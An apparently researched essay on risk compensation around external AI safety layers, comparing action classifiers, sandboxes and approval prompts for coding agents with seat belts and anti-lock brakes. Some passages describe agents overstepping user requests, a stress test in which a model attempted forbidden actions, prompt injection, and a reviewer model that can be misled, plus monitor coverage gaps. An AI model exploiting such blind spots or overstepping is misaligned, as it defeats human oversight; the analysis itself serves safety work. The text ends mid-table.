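# Do external safety layers lead deployers and users to take more risk with AI systems?

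## What counts as a safety layer and what counts as taking more risk

An external safety layer is a protection placed around an AI model rather than trained into it. Organisations that deploy models usually add such layers, including filters on inputs and outputs, programs that check each action before it runs, restricted computing environments, and prompts that ask a person for permission. Road-safety researchers have worried for decades that people take more risk when they feel better protected, which is called risk compensation. For example, drivers with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely and so lose some of the safety that the brakes add.

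External safety layers could make both deployers and users of AI less careful. A deployer (an organisation that chooses an AI system, configures it and puts it into use) might become less careful about which model it picks. A user (a person who works with the deployed system and acts on its output) might become less careful about relying on it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the company that trained the model is often neither.

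Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code waits for the developer's approval before most such actions. In auto mode, a second model "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A developer who now reads no commands is taking less care than one who reads every line. It is less clear whether that developer runs more risk than before, since users were already approving 97% of the prompts and approving a command without reading it gives no protection. The change in risk depends on what the second model examines,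 what the developer would have caught, and what the developer does with the time saved.

### The layers and what each one examines

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safeguards that developers apply during training, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, from those added when the model becomes part of a product. External layers are the second kind. The common types differ a good deal in what they examine and in how much of their work the user notices.

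| Layer | What it examines | What it can stop | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's request, or text that an agent fetches from files and web pages | Dangerous requests; hostile instructions hidden in fetched text | Often nothing |
| Output filter | The model's reply | Harmful or forbidden content | A refusal or a missing answer |
| Action classifier | Each command before it runs | Deletions, data leaks, steps beyond what the user asked for | Little, until it blocks something |
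| Sandbox | Nothing: it limits what the agent can reach | Writing or connecting outside the limits | A failed action, or a request to go outside |
| Approval prompt | Whatever the person reads | Whatever the person rejects | Every request |

A checker's catch rate is the fraction of errors or dangerous actions it detects, and its coverage is the range of hazards it can detect. People easily mistake a high catch rate for broad coverage, but the two can differ widely, as they do in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox by default keeps Codex off the network and lets it write only to the project's workspace, while a separate approval policy determines when it must ask to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option that sends those requests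 to a reviewing model instead of the user. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. But in an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. It examined the other 720 and refused seven. Harm that an agent can do inside the workspace, such as wrecking the code there, is therefore outside the reviewer's coverage, however high its catch rate.

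Anthropic draws the line elsewhere in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file edits inside the project skip the classifier, because the developer can inspect them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier. At first it received only those actions and the user's messages. By August 2026 Anthropic had also given it some facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the repository's current state. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes fetched text so that instructions planted there cannot influence it (prompt injection). Without this text, the classifier cannot tell, for example, whether an agent about to cancel a job that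 the user never named looked the name up or made it up.

A person at an approval prompt also sees only part of what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 incident reports, notes that prompts show commands but not their effects on files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

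Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set limits on the agent's reach, 15 used approval prompts and 14 accepted written policies. Plain-language policies are a borderline case of a safety layer, since they work only if the model obeys them. Wang and colleagues counted no system in which a model judged whether an action matched the user's intent, but Claude Code and Codex now both offer such a check. GitHub's Copilot made a milder one generally available in October 2026. It passes requests that a model classes as clearly safe and sends the rest to the user, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*.

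People can take more risk in response to a protection only if they know about it. Hedlund's 2000 review, as summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), lists the visibility of a safety measure among the conditions for risk compensation. Wang and colleagues observe that users who cannot perceive a safeguard cannot adjust their trust in it. But users may still know from an announcement that a hidden AI check exists, which gives them a reason to be less careful without any experience of what the check misses.

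### Three changes in behaviour

"Taking more risk" can mean taking less care over each task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved, without close review, some of the actions it took while writing that code.

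Taking more risk can also mean using a system more often, or for riskier jobs, with the same care each time. Anthropic presents auto mode partly as a way to leave an agent running for hours, and the robotics company Nuro uses it to run research agents overnight. The number of unwatched commands can rise even if everyone at Nuro is as careful as before.

Increased risk-taking is hardest to see from outside when it happens before anyone uses the system, as when a deployer picks a less safe model or cuts testing short because it expects the safety layer to catch failures. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how this could happen without a deliberate decision. Under one kind of stress test, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden action in 82% of cases, but external controls blocked some attempts, so the action took effect in only 41%. A deployer who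 counted only completed violations would rate this model as equal to one that attempted violations half as often and had no controls.

### Four causes that look alike

A developer who has stopped reading commands may have done so for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ with them.

Risk compensation depends on a belief about protection. A developer who knows about the classifier feels safer and becomes less careful. Its extreme form is risk homeostasis, the claim that people adjust their behavior until risk returns to a fixed target level, so that no protection helps for long. This claim already appears in writing about AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) states as a fact that operators use seat belts and similar features "to equalize their risk tolerance", which is a much stronger claim than risk compensation, since compensation doesn't require risk to return to a fixed level.

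Automation complacency does not require such a belief. It means watching an automated system less closely because it usually works, and people are more prone to it when they are busy with something else. A related problem, automation bias, means relying on a machine's advice, or on its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The developer who takes the absence of a warning as proof that a command is harmless shows automation bias. Approval fatigue means approving requests by habit after seeing many harmless ones, and it can develop even when the approval prompt is the only safety layer.

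Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. A failure in these systems would mostly hurt people other than the developers approving the actions, so the result fits moral hazard, but it would also fit heavier workloads or stricter tools that prompt more often.

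Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each checker does less because another is there. This could happen with file edits in Claude Code. The classifier skips them because a person is expected to review the code, but 69% of the developers in the survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. If a developer also skips the review, assuming that the classifier has checked the edits, they go unchecked.

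In principle, changing one thing at a time can separate these causes. Telling people that the layer is weaker than they thought should make them more careful if they are compensating for it, but have little effect if they are merely habituated. Making them pay for the damage should reduce risk-taking caused by moral hazard, and telling them that nobody else is checking should reduce risk-taking caused by diffusion of responsibility. Usage records seldom allow such tests. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval doesn't necessarily reflect growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Defaults make the causes even harder to separate, because people who never thought about the layer can hardly be compensating for it. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026)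 describes moving all work into auto mode in June as a deliberate choice, but notes that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

Wu and colleagues found no significant association in any of 110 pairings of a safeguard with a development activity. This is a small piece of evidence against the simplest account of risk compensation. If safeguards made developers bolder, those who used more of them should have granted their agents more autonomy. The data are self-reports from a single moment, so they cannot show what any developer did after adding a safeguard.

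### When doing more is reasonable

It is often sensible to trade some of the safety a protection adds for speed or convenience. If a checker makes each unattended hour of an agent's work much safer, a developer might respond by leaving the agent unattended for more hours. The extra hours add risk, but the developer gets more done and may still face less total risk than without the checker.

Taking more risk because of a safety layer becomes a problem when the layer is weaker than the person believes. OpenAI found in testing that its reviewer "could be misled into approving commands", and it tells users not to treat the reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic also advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who has read only that a model now checks the commands may not know about either warning.

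Accepting more risk for a benefit is also a problem when the harm falls on others. A developer may rationally accept a slightly higher chance of leaking a customer database in return for getting the week's work done faster, but the customers don't share that benefit and had no say in the decision.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that a layer removes a fraction e of the harm that would occur if nobody changed their behaviour, and that changed behaviour multiplies exposure to harm by m. The harm that remains, as a share of the original, is

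(1 − e) × m.

If behaviour stays the same, m is 1 and the benefit is e. If m rises, the benefit shrinks by (1 − e)(m − 1). The offset share is the fraction of a protection's expected benefit that is lost because people change their behaviour, so

offset share = (1 − e)(m − 1) / e.

The benefit disappears when m = 1 / (1 − e). In these terms, risk homeostasis is the claim that m always rises to that value.

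The controls around Llama 3.1 stopped half of the attempted violations, so e was 0.5. If a deployer, reassured by them, switched to a model that attempted 20% more violations, m would be 1.2. Remaining harm would be 60% of the original instead of the 50% the deployer expected, and the offset share would be 20%. A model that attempted twice as many violations would cancel the whole benefit. With e at 0.9, the same 20% increase would leave 12% of the harm and an offset share of about 2%, and exposure would have to rise tenfold to cancel the protection. Strong layers can therefore reduce harm even when behaviour changes a lot, but only if they are as strong as people believe. Someone who believes e is 0.9 may think a fivefold increase in use is safe, since it should still halve the harm. If e is actually 0.5, harm rises to two and a half times its original level.

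The value of e depends on coverage as well as catch rate. If a checker covers dangerous actions that account for 60% of all harm and catches 90% of them, its e is only 0.54. Similarly, m has to include how bad each failure is as well as how many chances there are for one. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, gives the example of a rock climber whose chalk lets her climb higher before she slips. She is less likely to fall from any given hold, but her eventual fall is worse because she is higher up.

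The same formula applies to lost care. A person who used to catch a fraction h of dangerous actions and now catches none multiplies exposure by 1 / (1 − h). That equals the break-even value when h equals e, so a layer that fully replaces a person's checking helps only if it catches more than the person did. Anthropic's classifier, as it stood in March 2026, missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Switching to it would cut the harm that gets through from 50% to 17% for a developer who used to catch half of such actions, but raise it from 10% to 17% for one who caught 90%. Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Hardly any developers know what share of dangerous actions they catch, but those who catch less than about 70% probably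 gain from the switch, and those who catch more than about 91% probably lose.

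## What the theories predict

The size of m depends on how people respond to feeling protected, which researchers were arguing about long before seat belts. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a literature review, quotes a 1938 paper by Gibson and Crooks on car brakes. Gibson and Crooks thought a driver with better brakes would soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. Later theories differ on how much of a protection's safety benefit people offset in this way, and on whether they do it knowingly.

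### Peltzman's drivers

The economist Sam Peltzman proposed in 1975 that drivers choose how much risk to take, much as workers choose between leisure and income. In return for risk, drivers get what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and anything else they can gain by giving up some safety. Because a seat belt lowers the risk that comes with each unit of intensity, the theory predicts that drivers will choose more of it. Peltzman and Strong say in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that belts encourage reckless driving by making a crash less likely to hurt the driver.

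A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, has a small model of this choice. Let x be the risk of an accident, between 0 and 1, and let intensity equal S × x, where S measures how good the car's safety features are. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and maximises

(1 − x) × S × x.

S only scales this expression, so the best x is 0.5 for any S. If S doubles from 1 to 2, the driver in the model doubles intensity from 0.5 to 1, and the risk stays at 0.5. An engineer would expect the driver to keep intensity at 0.5, which would halve the risk to 0.25. The driver's higher intensity cancels all of that reduction, so the offset share is 100%.

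That result depends on the preferences the model assumes, and a small change to them undoes it. Suppose the driver gains nothing from intensity above 0.6, perhaps because traffic allows no more. With S at 2, the driver then chooses a risk of 0.3, and the offset share is only 20%. LibreTexts therefore concludes that theory alone cannot determine how much offsetting to expect. Peltzman thought the offset was virtually complete, but he based that on crash data.

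Risk compensation theory predicts that drivers who wear seat belts will take more risks, and that some of the extra risk will fall on pedestrians, whom the belts don't protect. Similarly, a sandbox that protects a developer's laptop might encourage the developer to ship more agent-written code to customers, whom the sandbox doesn't protect.

### Wilde's thermostat

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk, which is the amount they will accept in exchange for the benefits of a risky activity. They keep comparing it with the risk they perceive, and become bolder or more careful until the two match. In *Safety Incentive Programmes*, Wilde (2011) compares this to a thermostat. A draught cools the house for a while, but only a new setting changes the average temperature for good. The accidents people see and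 hear about correspond to the thermometer. To lower the target level of risk, Wilde recommends rewarding people for having no accidents.

A favourite example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. According to Vrolix, deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their old level within about a year. Wilde's explanation is that drivers at first overestimated the danger and then learned that the roads were no more dangerous than before. His explanation is plausible, but the episode is weak evidence for a fixed target level of risk, because any theory in which drivers respond to perceived danger predicts the same pattern. That includes theories in which a real improvement to cars or roads saves lives permanently.

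A more serious problem is that the theory is very hard to refute. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, calls it "plausible but untestable", because nobody can measure a target level of risk and no index covers every kind of accident loss. Wilde's example of a safer cigarette shows why the index matters. If each cigarette became half as deadly, he argues, smokers would smoke twice as much and more people would take up smoking, but they would cut down on other unhealthy habits, so total deaths from lifestyle would stay about the same. To refute this, a researcher would have to add up all the risks in people's lives. Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, likewise notes that Wilde's equilibrium involves three kinds of behavioural choice, only one of which is adjusting one's conduct within the risky activity.

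The theory is also hard to refute because, without an independent measure of the target, a defender can explain any lasting fall in accidents as a fall in the target. Wilde accepts that the accident rate per kilometre driven has fallen a great deal, but says that the rate per head of population shows no downward trend once one allows for periods of high unemployment, when the target is lower. He may be right, but checking this would require such a measure. Wilde does make one claim that is nearly definite enough to test, namely that the accident rate per hour on the road does not depend in the long run on vehicles, roads or driving skill.

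Even if Wilde is right about roads, the feedback mechanism he describes may not work for AI. It depends on people learning about accidents, and a developer whose agent has leaked a customer's data may not find out for months, if ever. Wilde accepts that actual risk can differ from the target level for as long as people consistently misjudge it. Developers who overrate a safety layer could therefore keep taking more risk than they want to.

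### Hedlund's four conditions

In a 2000 review, Hedlund takes a more practical approach and tries to work out which measures people will compensate for. In Vrolix's summary, people compensate only if they notice the measure, it affects them (physically or in how safe they feel), they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to change it. Here are these conditions applied to two very different layers.

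| Condition | Hidden output filter | Visible approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Do people notice it? | Users mostly don't. The deployer who installed it does | Users see it at every request |
| Does it affect them? | It may reassure the deployer | It interrupts users and makes them feel in control |
| Have they a motive to change? | The deployer could use a cheaper model or release sooner | Users could work faster |
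| Are they free to change? | The deployer usually is | Users can approve without reading, or give the agent riskier jobs |

The conditions imply that a hidden filter will not change most users' behaviour but will lead the deployer to take more risk. A study of users alone would then find no compensation, even though the deployer was taking more risk.

The approval prompt meets all four conditions. Brakes still work when a driver speeds because of them, but the prompt no longer protects a user who stops reading it because it feels safe. An employer can limit the damage by setting some permissions centrally, which takes away part of the user's freedom to respond.

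Vrolix also reports that several road-safety researchers have suggested that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. Drivers can feel the effect of better brakes every day, but they feel the effect of an airbag only in a crash. If the same is true of AI systems, a classifier that regularly blocks dangerous commands should change behaviour more than a nightly backup. The prediction for an undo button is less clear, because it only limits damage but people use it often.

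Hedlund's conditions help identify who might respond. They have no weights, so a deployer cannot use them to predict whether the offset share will be 5% or 50%.

### When safety work backfires

A simple economic model of an AI company shows how the response can be larger than the protection. The company chooses a single number, C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S, which makes any given C less dangerous. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S). The company values a catastrophe at 0 and a good outcome at C + k, where k is how much better life without the system would be than a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

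exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or no deployment if S is below k. If k is 1, the company deploys nothing when S is also 1, so there is no risk. When S is 2, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 39%. The chance rises to 53% at S = 4 and 59% at S = 10. More safety work makes catastrophe more likely because it turns a system that was too dangerous to use into one that is worth the risk. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

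Flying did eventually become much safer, and the model can reproduce that too. People gain only so much by flying more recklessly. Suppose the company likewise has no use for a C above 3. At S = 4 it has reached that limit, and further safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 26% at S = 10 and to about 10% at S = 30.

A safety layer can therefore backfire in this way only if people are now holding back for safety's sake. If a company is already moving as fast as it can and wants to, making its system safer can't speed it up. The effect seems to differ between decisions involving the same layer. Developers who approve 97% of an agent's commands show little caution at the approval prompt, so a classifier can't reduce it much. But the same developers may still refuse to leave the agent running unattended overnight, and a classifier could well persuade them to do so.

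Mistaken beliefs about safety work can raise or lower the risk. If the company thinks twice as much has been done as actually has, it chooses C = 2S − k. At S = 4, with no upper limit on C, the chance of catastrophe is then 83% instead of 53%. If it thinks only half as much has been done, it chooses C = S/2 − k and the chance is 22%. Some safety work involves finding out how dangerous a system is, which may persuade people to hold back more. People also take time to compensate, so even a protection they eventually cancel out by taking more risk may prevent harm in the meantime.

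### The climber's argument

In *AI Safety*, three philosophers extend the rock climber example to an argument against AI safety measures in general. They assume that AI will eventually fail disastrously, which they suggest could mean killing at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the world to be. They argue that safety measures postpone the first failure while AI becomes more powerful, which makes the expected outcome worse. They conclude that people shouldn't use safety measures.

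This argument doesn't require anyone to become careless. The danger grows simply because the development of more powerful AI continues for longer. The philosophers exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous later. They also don't object to ordinary efforts to limit damage, unless those efforts speed up the development of more powerful AI.

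Whether disaster is certain to happen eventually depends on how quickly its yearly chance falls. If the chance stays at 10% forever, disaster is certain. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that disaster ever happens is only about 19%. The philosophers doubt that safety can improve that quickly, because it depends on fallible people, rules and off switches, and because near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, which doing damage does not. They may well be right that reliability has a limit. But if that limit left a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the average wait would be 100 years instead of 10, and AI may not keep getting more dangerous for that long.

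A later failure probably need not be worse, either. The philosophers imagine fixing handles to the cliff that help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, and they grant that this could be a great idea. A sandbox works in a similar way, since it allows longer unattended runs but also limits what a failing agent can reach.

The argument's focus on the first failure is its weakest part when applied to everyday failures. Suppose the damage from a failure grows by 5% a month, and a layer reduces failures from one a month to one a year. The first failure with the layer is 71% worse than the first failure without it. But if a failure at the start does 1 unit of damage, the layer reduces total damage over the year from 16.7 units to 1.8. The philosophers consider a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and someone can save only the village.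 Saving the village is obviously still right, even though it makes the first attack larger.

They answer that AI disasters may not be independent in this way. A small disaster might prompt precautions that avert a larger one, and AI that looks safe might attract funding that brings dangerous AI sooner. Both claims are about how people react to accidents and to apparent safety, and the argument needs evidence for them that the climber example can't provide.

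### Layers that weaken one another

Deployers often use several layers so that one can catch what another misses. In a 2004 paper on nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways in which redundancy can make things worse. Backups can share a common failure. Every extra guard at a nuclear site is also one more person who might help a thief, and the same planted instruction may work on both an agent and the model that reviews it. People can also shirk, each leaving the work to the others. Finally, they can overcompensate by running the system harder because they trust the backups.

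In 1997, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how a system's defences can weaken unnoticed. When a system has several defences, breaking one usually has no visible effect because the others still hold. Under pressure to save money and effort, each group lets its own defence weaken without seeing that the other groups have done the same, and an ordinary mistake can then cause a disaster. This can happen without anyone feeling safer or choosing to run more risk. For example, a developer may approve commands unread for a year without causing harm, because the sandbox contains any damage. A colleague who then loosens the sandbox will have no warning that the approvals have stopped working.

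Even an organisation that foresees all this might let its people's skills decline. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays for practice and training so that its staff can find errors alongside an automated checker, which sometimes goes down. While the checker works, skilled staff catch some of the errors it would miss. A better checker leaves fewer of those, so skill earns less and the organisation pays for less of it. Three simulated organisations differ only in the quality of their checker:

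| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The simulated organisations bear the full loss from every missed error and expect their staff to lose skill, so they are not being careless. The best checker is still the best choice on average. Over a long run of working periods and outages, an organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest. During outages, however, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. Which checker is safer therefore depends on when the dangerous errors occur, and an attacker could wait for an outage.

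Gan and Gan find that moral hazard makes matters worse. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%. Promising to retrain staff once the checker fails helps little. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum. The central result depends on the checker and the staff supplying information that can substitute for each other. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, and improving them need not lead an organisation to cut training.

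Companies can leave safety to each other as well. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a game in which a company builds a general model with some level of safety, and a specialist firm then adapts it and may add more. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two firms share, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If their costs are equal and they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the model maker can add nothing, because the specialist must supply all 0.49 itself and still makes a small profit. Safety falls slightly, and the model maker's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25.

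The fall in safety can be much larger when the model maker takes more of the revenue. If it takes 80%, a required level of 0.31 can lower safety from 0.50 to 0.31. The rule backfires only when it requires less safety than the firms would have achieved anyway. A law that required only deployers to add a modest filter might therefore lead model makers to spend less on safety in training. Laufer and colleagues also find that well-chosen requirements on both firms help. With equal revenue shares, requiring 0.5 from the model maker and 1 from the finished product doubles safety and raises both firms' profits, because each can rely on the other's effort.

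### Two checkers, one of them a person

The case for adding imperfect checkers is still strong. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) gives the example of a laboratory researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If they miss hazards independently, they both miss 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). Under the same assumption, the assistant reduces misses from 50% to 15% for a tired researcher who spots half of the hazards. Radpour expects the errors to be largely independent because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. The assistant would add nothing if it spotted only hazards that the researcher would have spotted too.

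This calculation keeps the researcher's own catch rate fixed, although Radpour recognises that uncritical deference to the AI is the most dangerous case. Suppose instead that a person who catches 80% of errors alone gets a layer that catches 90% of the errors it covers, and that the person's own rate then falls to 30%. On covered errors, misses fall from 20% to 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. On errors outside the layer's coverage, where the person is the only check, misses rise from 20% to 70%. If a share u of all errors lies outside the coverage, the layer does net harm when

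0.07 × (1 − u) + 0.7 × u > 0.2,

which happens once u is above about 21%. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the two checkers miss covered errors independently. The break-even point moves a great deal with the person's remaining care:

| Person's catch rate with the layer | Misses on covered errors | Misses on uncovered errors | Layer does net harm if uncovered errors exceed |
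|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 20% | Never |
| 60% | 4% | 40% | 44% |
| 30% | 7% | 70% | 21% |
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 11% |

Improving the layer helps less than one might expect. If it caught 99% of covered errors instead of 90%, and the person still caught 30%, the break-even point would rise only from 21% to 28%. If the better layer led the person to stop checking, just as the organisation with the best checker stopped all routine practice, the break-even point would fall to 19%, below the 21% for the weaker layer.

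However, the person's care need not fall equally for all errors. If someone knows which errors the layer can't detect and keeps catching 80% of those, the layer reduces total misses no matter how narrow its coverage is.

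## Crash records for seat belts, anti-lock brakes and newer car systems

Theory doesn't determine how large the offset is, so researchers have looked for it in crash records, mostly in two ways. They compare the number of lives a device saves with the number engineers predicted assuming people would drive as before. They also look for extra harm to people the device doesn't protect. For example, if more drivers wear seat belts and more pedestrians then die, the belts may have made drivers less careful.

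Both methods can mislead. A device may save fewer lives than predicted because engineers overrated it, and pedestrian deaths may rise because more people are walking. The second method also works poorly for devices that protect pedestrians directly, such as better brakes, because that protection can hide any harm from bolder driving.

### Peltzman's data and his critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. According to the abstract of Peltzman's 1975 paper, as quoted by LibreTexts, engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. Peltzman related trends in road deaths to economic and other variables and concluded that regulation had not reduced deaths. His data over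 time suggested that fewer car occupants were dying, but that there were more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. His comparisons between places did not show this pattern.

If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, the devices prevent a sixth of deaths when behaviour stays the same. In the terms used earlier, e is about 0.17, and a 20% rise in exposure to harm is enough to cancel the benefit. Peltzman's claim could therefore be true without drivers having become wildly reckless. But a fairly small error could also produce his result. If his method underestimated by a sixth how many people would have died without regulation, it would have shown no benefit when there was one.

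In his abstract, Peltzman attributes the offset to driver behaviour and also to "nonregulatory demand for safety", meaning that people would have bought some of this protection without a law. That second part isn't risk compensation, because a law requiring what people were already buying saves few extra lives even if nobody drives differently. Later that year, in the monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence more cautiously as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

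Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined Peltzman's assumptions, model and data and found his conclusions unwarranted. He argued that data Peltzman had not considered showed the standards were effective. The dispute continued into the 1980s. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, noted that many researchers thought the standards had failed to save lives. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no evidence of offsetting.

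The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that its vehicle standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. If that is even roughly right, the offset was far from complete. However, NHTSA is assessing its own rules, and like Peltzman, it has to estimate how many people would have died without them. LibreTexts makes a similar comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion. US deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, and LibreTexts argues that they should have fallen much further because cars became so much safer. Compensation could explain the shortfall, but LibreTexts itself mentions phone use as a suspected cause of the recent lack of progress.

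### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts allow a better test, because US states made them compulsory at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and every state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

In a simple comparison, states where more people wore seat belts had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav think this is because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, and that some earlier researchers mistook this pattern for compensation. Comparing organisations that use AI safety layers with those that don't has the same problem. Organisations with the riskiest agents have the most reason to install layers, so the layers could appear to cause accidents.

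To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement) raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that let police fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else (secondary enforcement) raised it by about 11. The timing of the laws seems to have depended mainly on politics, not on recent deaths, so the laws work somewhat like an experiment.

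The extra belt use clearly saved car occupants. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government's estimate was 5,536. They attribute the gap to the federal calculation, which inferred belt use from people in fatal crashes instead of counting belts at the roadside. If bolder driving explained the whole gap, it would offset 46% to 73% of the lives saved in the federal estimate.

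They found no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but this doesn't show that the effect is zero. The best estimate in one version of their model is that belt use slightly reduces these deaths, while in another it increases them by enough to cancel 13% of the lives saved inside cars. Given the usual margins of error, extra deaths could cancel up to about 20% of the lives saved in the first version and 40% in the second. The results are therefore strong evidence against a full offset but weak evidence against a modest one.

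One result still looks like compensation. When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, deaths among people outside cars rose by about 9% under primary enforcement in one version of the model. The rise disappeared in another version, and they could not explain it.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data extended to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced deaths among occupants by 5% to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the statistical method. The puzzling 9% rise in the earlier analysis was no longer statistically significant with the added data. Most tests found no added harm to people outside cars, but some did, including several that gave more weight to populous states.

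Their yearly estimates are especially relevant to risk homeostasis, which predicts that a safety benefit fades as drivers adjust. In the main analysis, primary laws reduced occupant deaths by about 5% in the year they took effect and by almost 9% after four or more years. Deaths showed no sign of returning to their old level, though stricter policing or rising belt use could have hidden some adjustment by drivers.

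### The anti-lock brake puzzle

Anti-lock brakes are the best-known case of a device that did well in tests but worse than expected on the road. Hard braking in an emergency can lock the wheels, which makes the car skid and stop responding to steering. Anti-lock brakes prevent this by releasing and reapplying the brakes many times a second.

Kahane and Dang's NHTSA report, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), reviews two decades of evidence. In 494 straight-line emergency stops on test tracks, no vehicle with working four-wheel anti-lock brakes swung off line. On every surface, some vehicles did when the system was switched off. Anti-lock brakes typically shortened stopping distances by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete, but lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels dig in.

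Insurance data gave the first sign of a problem with anti-lock brakes. In January 1994, the Highway Loss Data Institute compared claims for 1992 cars that had the brakes as standard with claims for the same models from 1991, which had none, and found little or no difference. Later that year, NHTSA published an analysis of fatal crashes that compared each type of crash with a control group, collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes should hardly affect. For every 1,000 control crashes, cars without anti-lock brakes had 422 fatal run-off-road crashes and cars with them had 540, an increase of 28%. Kahane and Dang later repeated the analysis with 13 years of data.

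| Type of fatal crash (passenger cars) | Effect of anti-lock brakes, 1989–93 | Effect, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | 28% more | 9% more |
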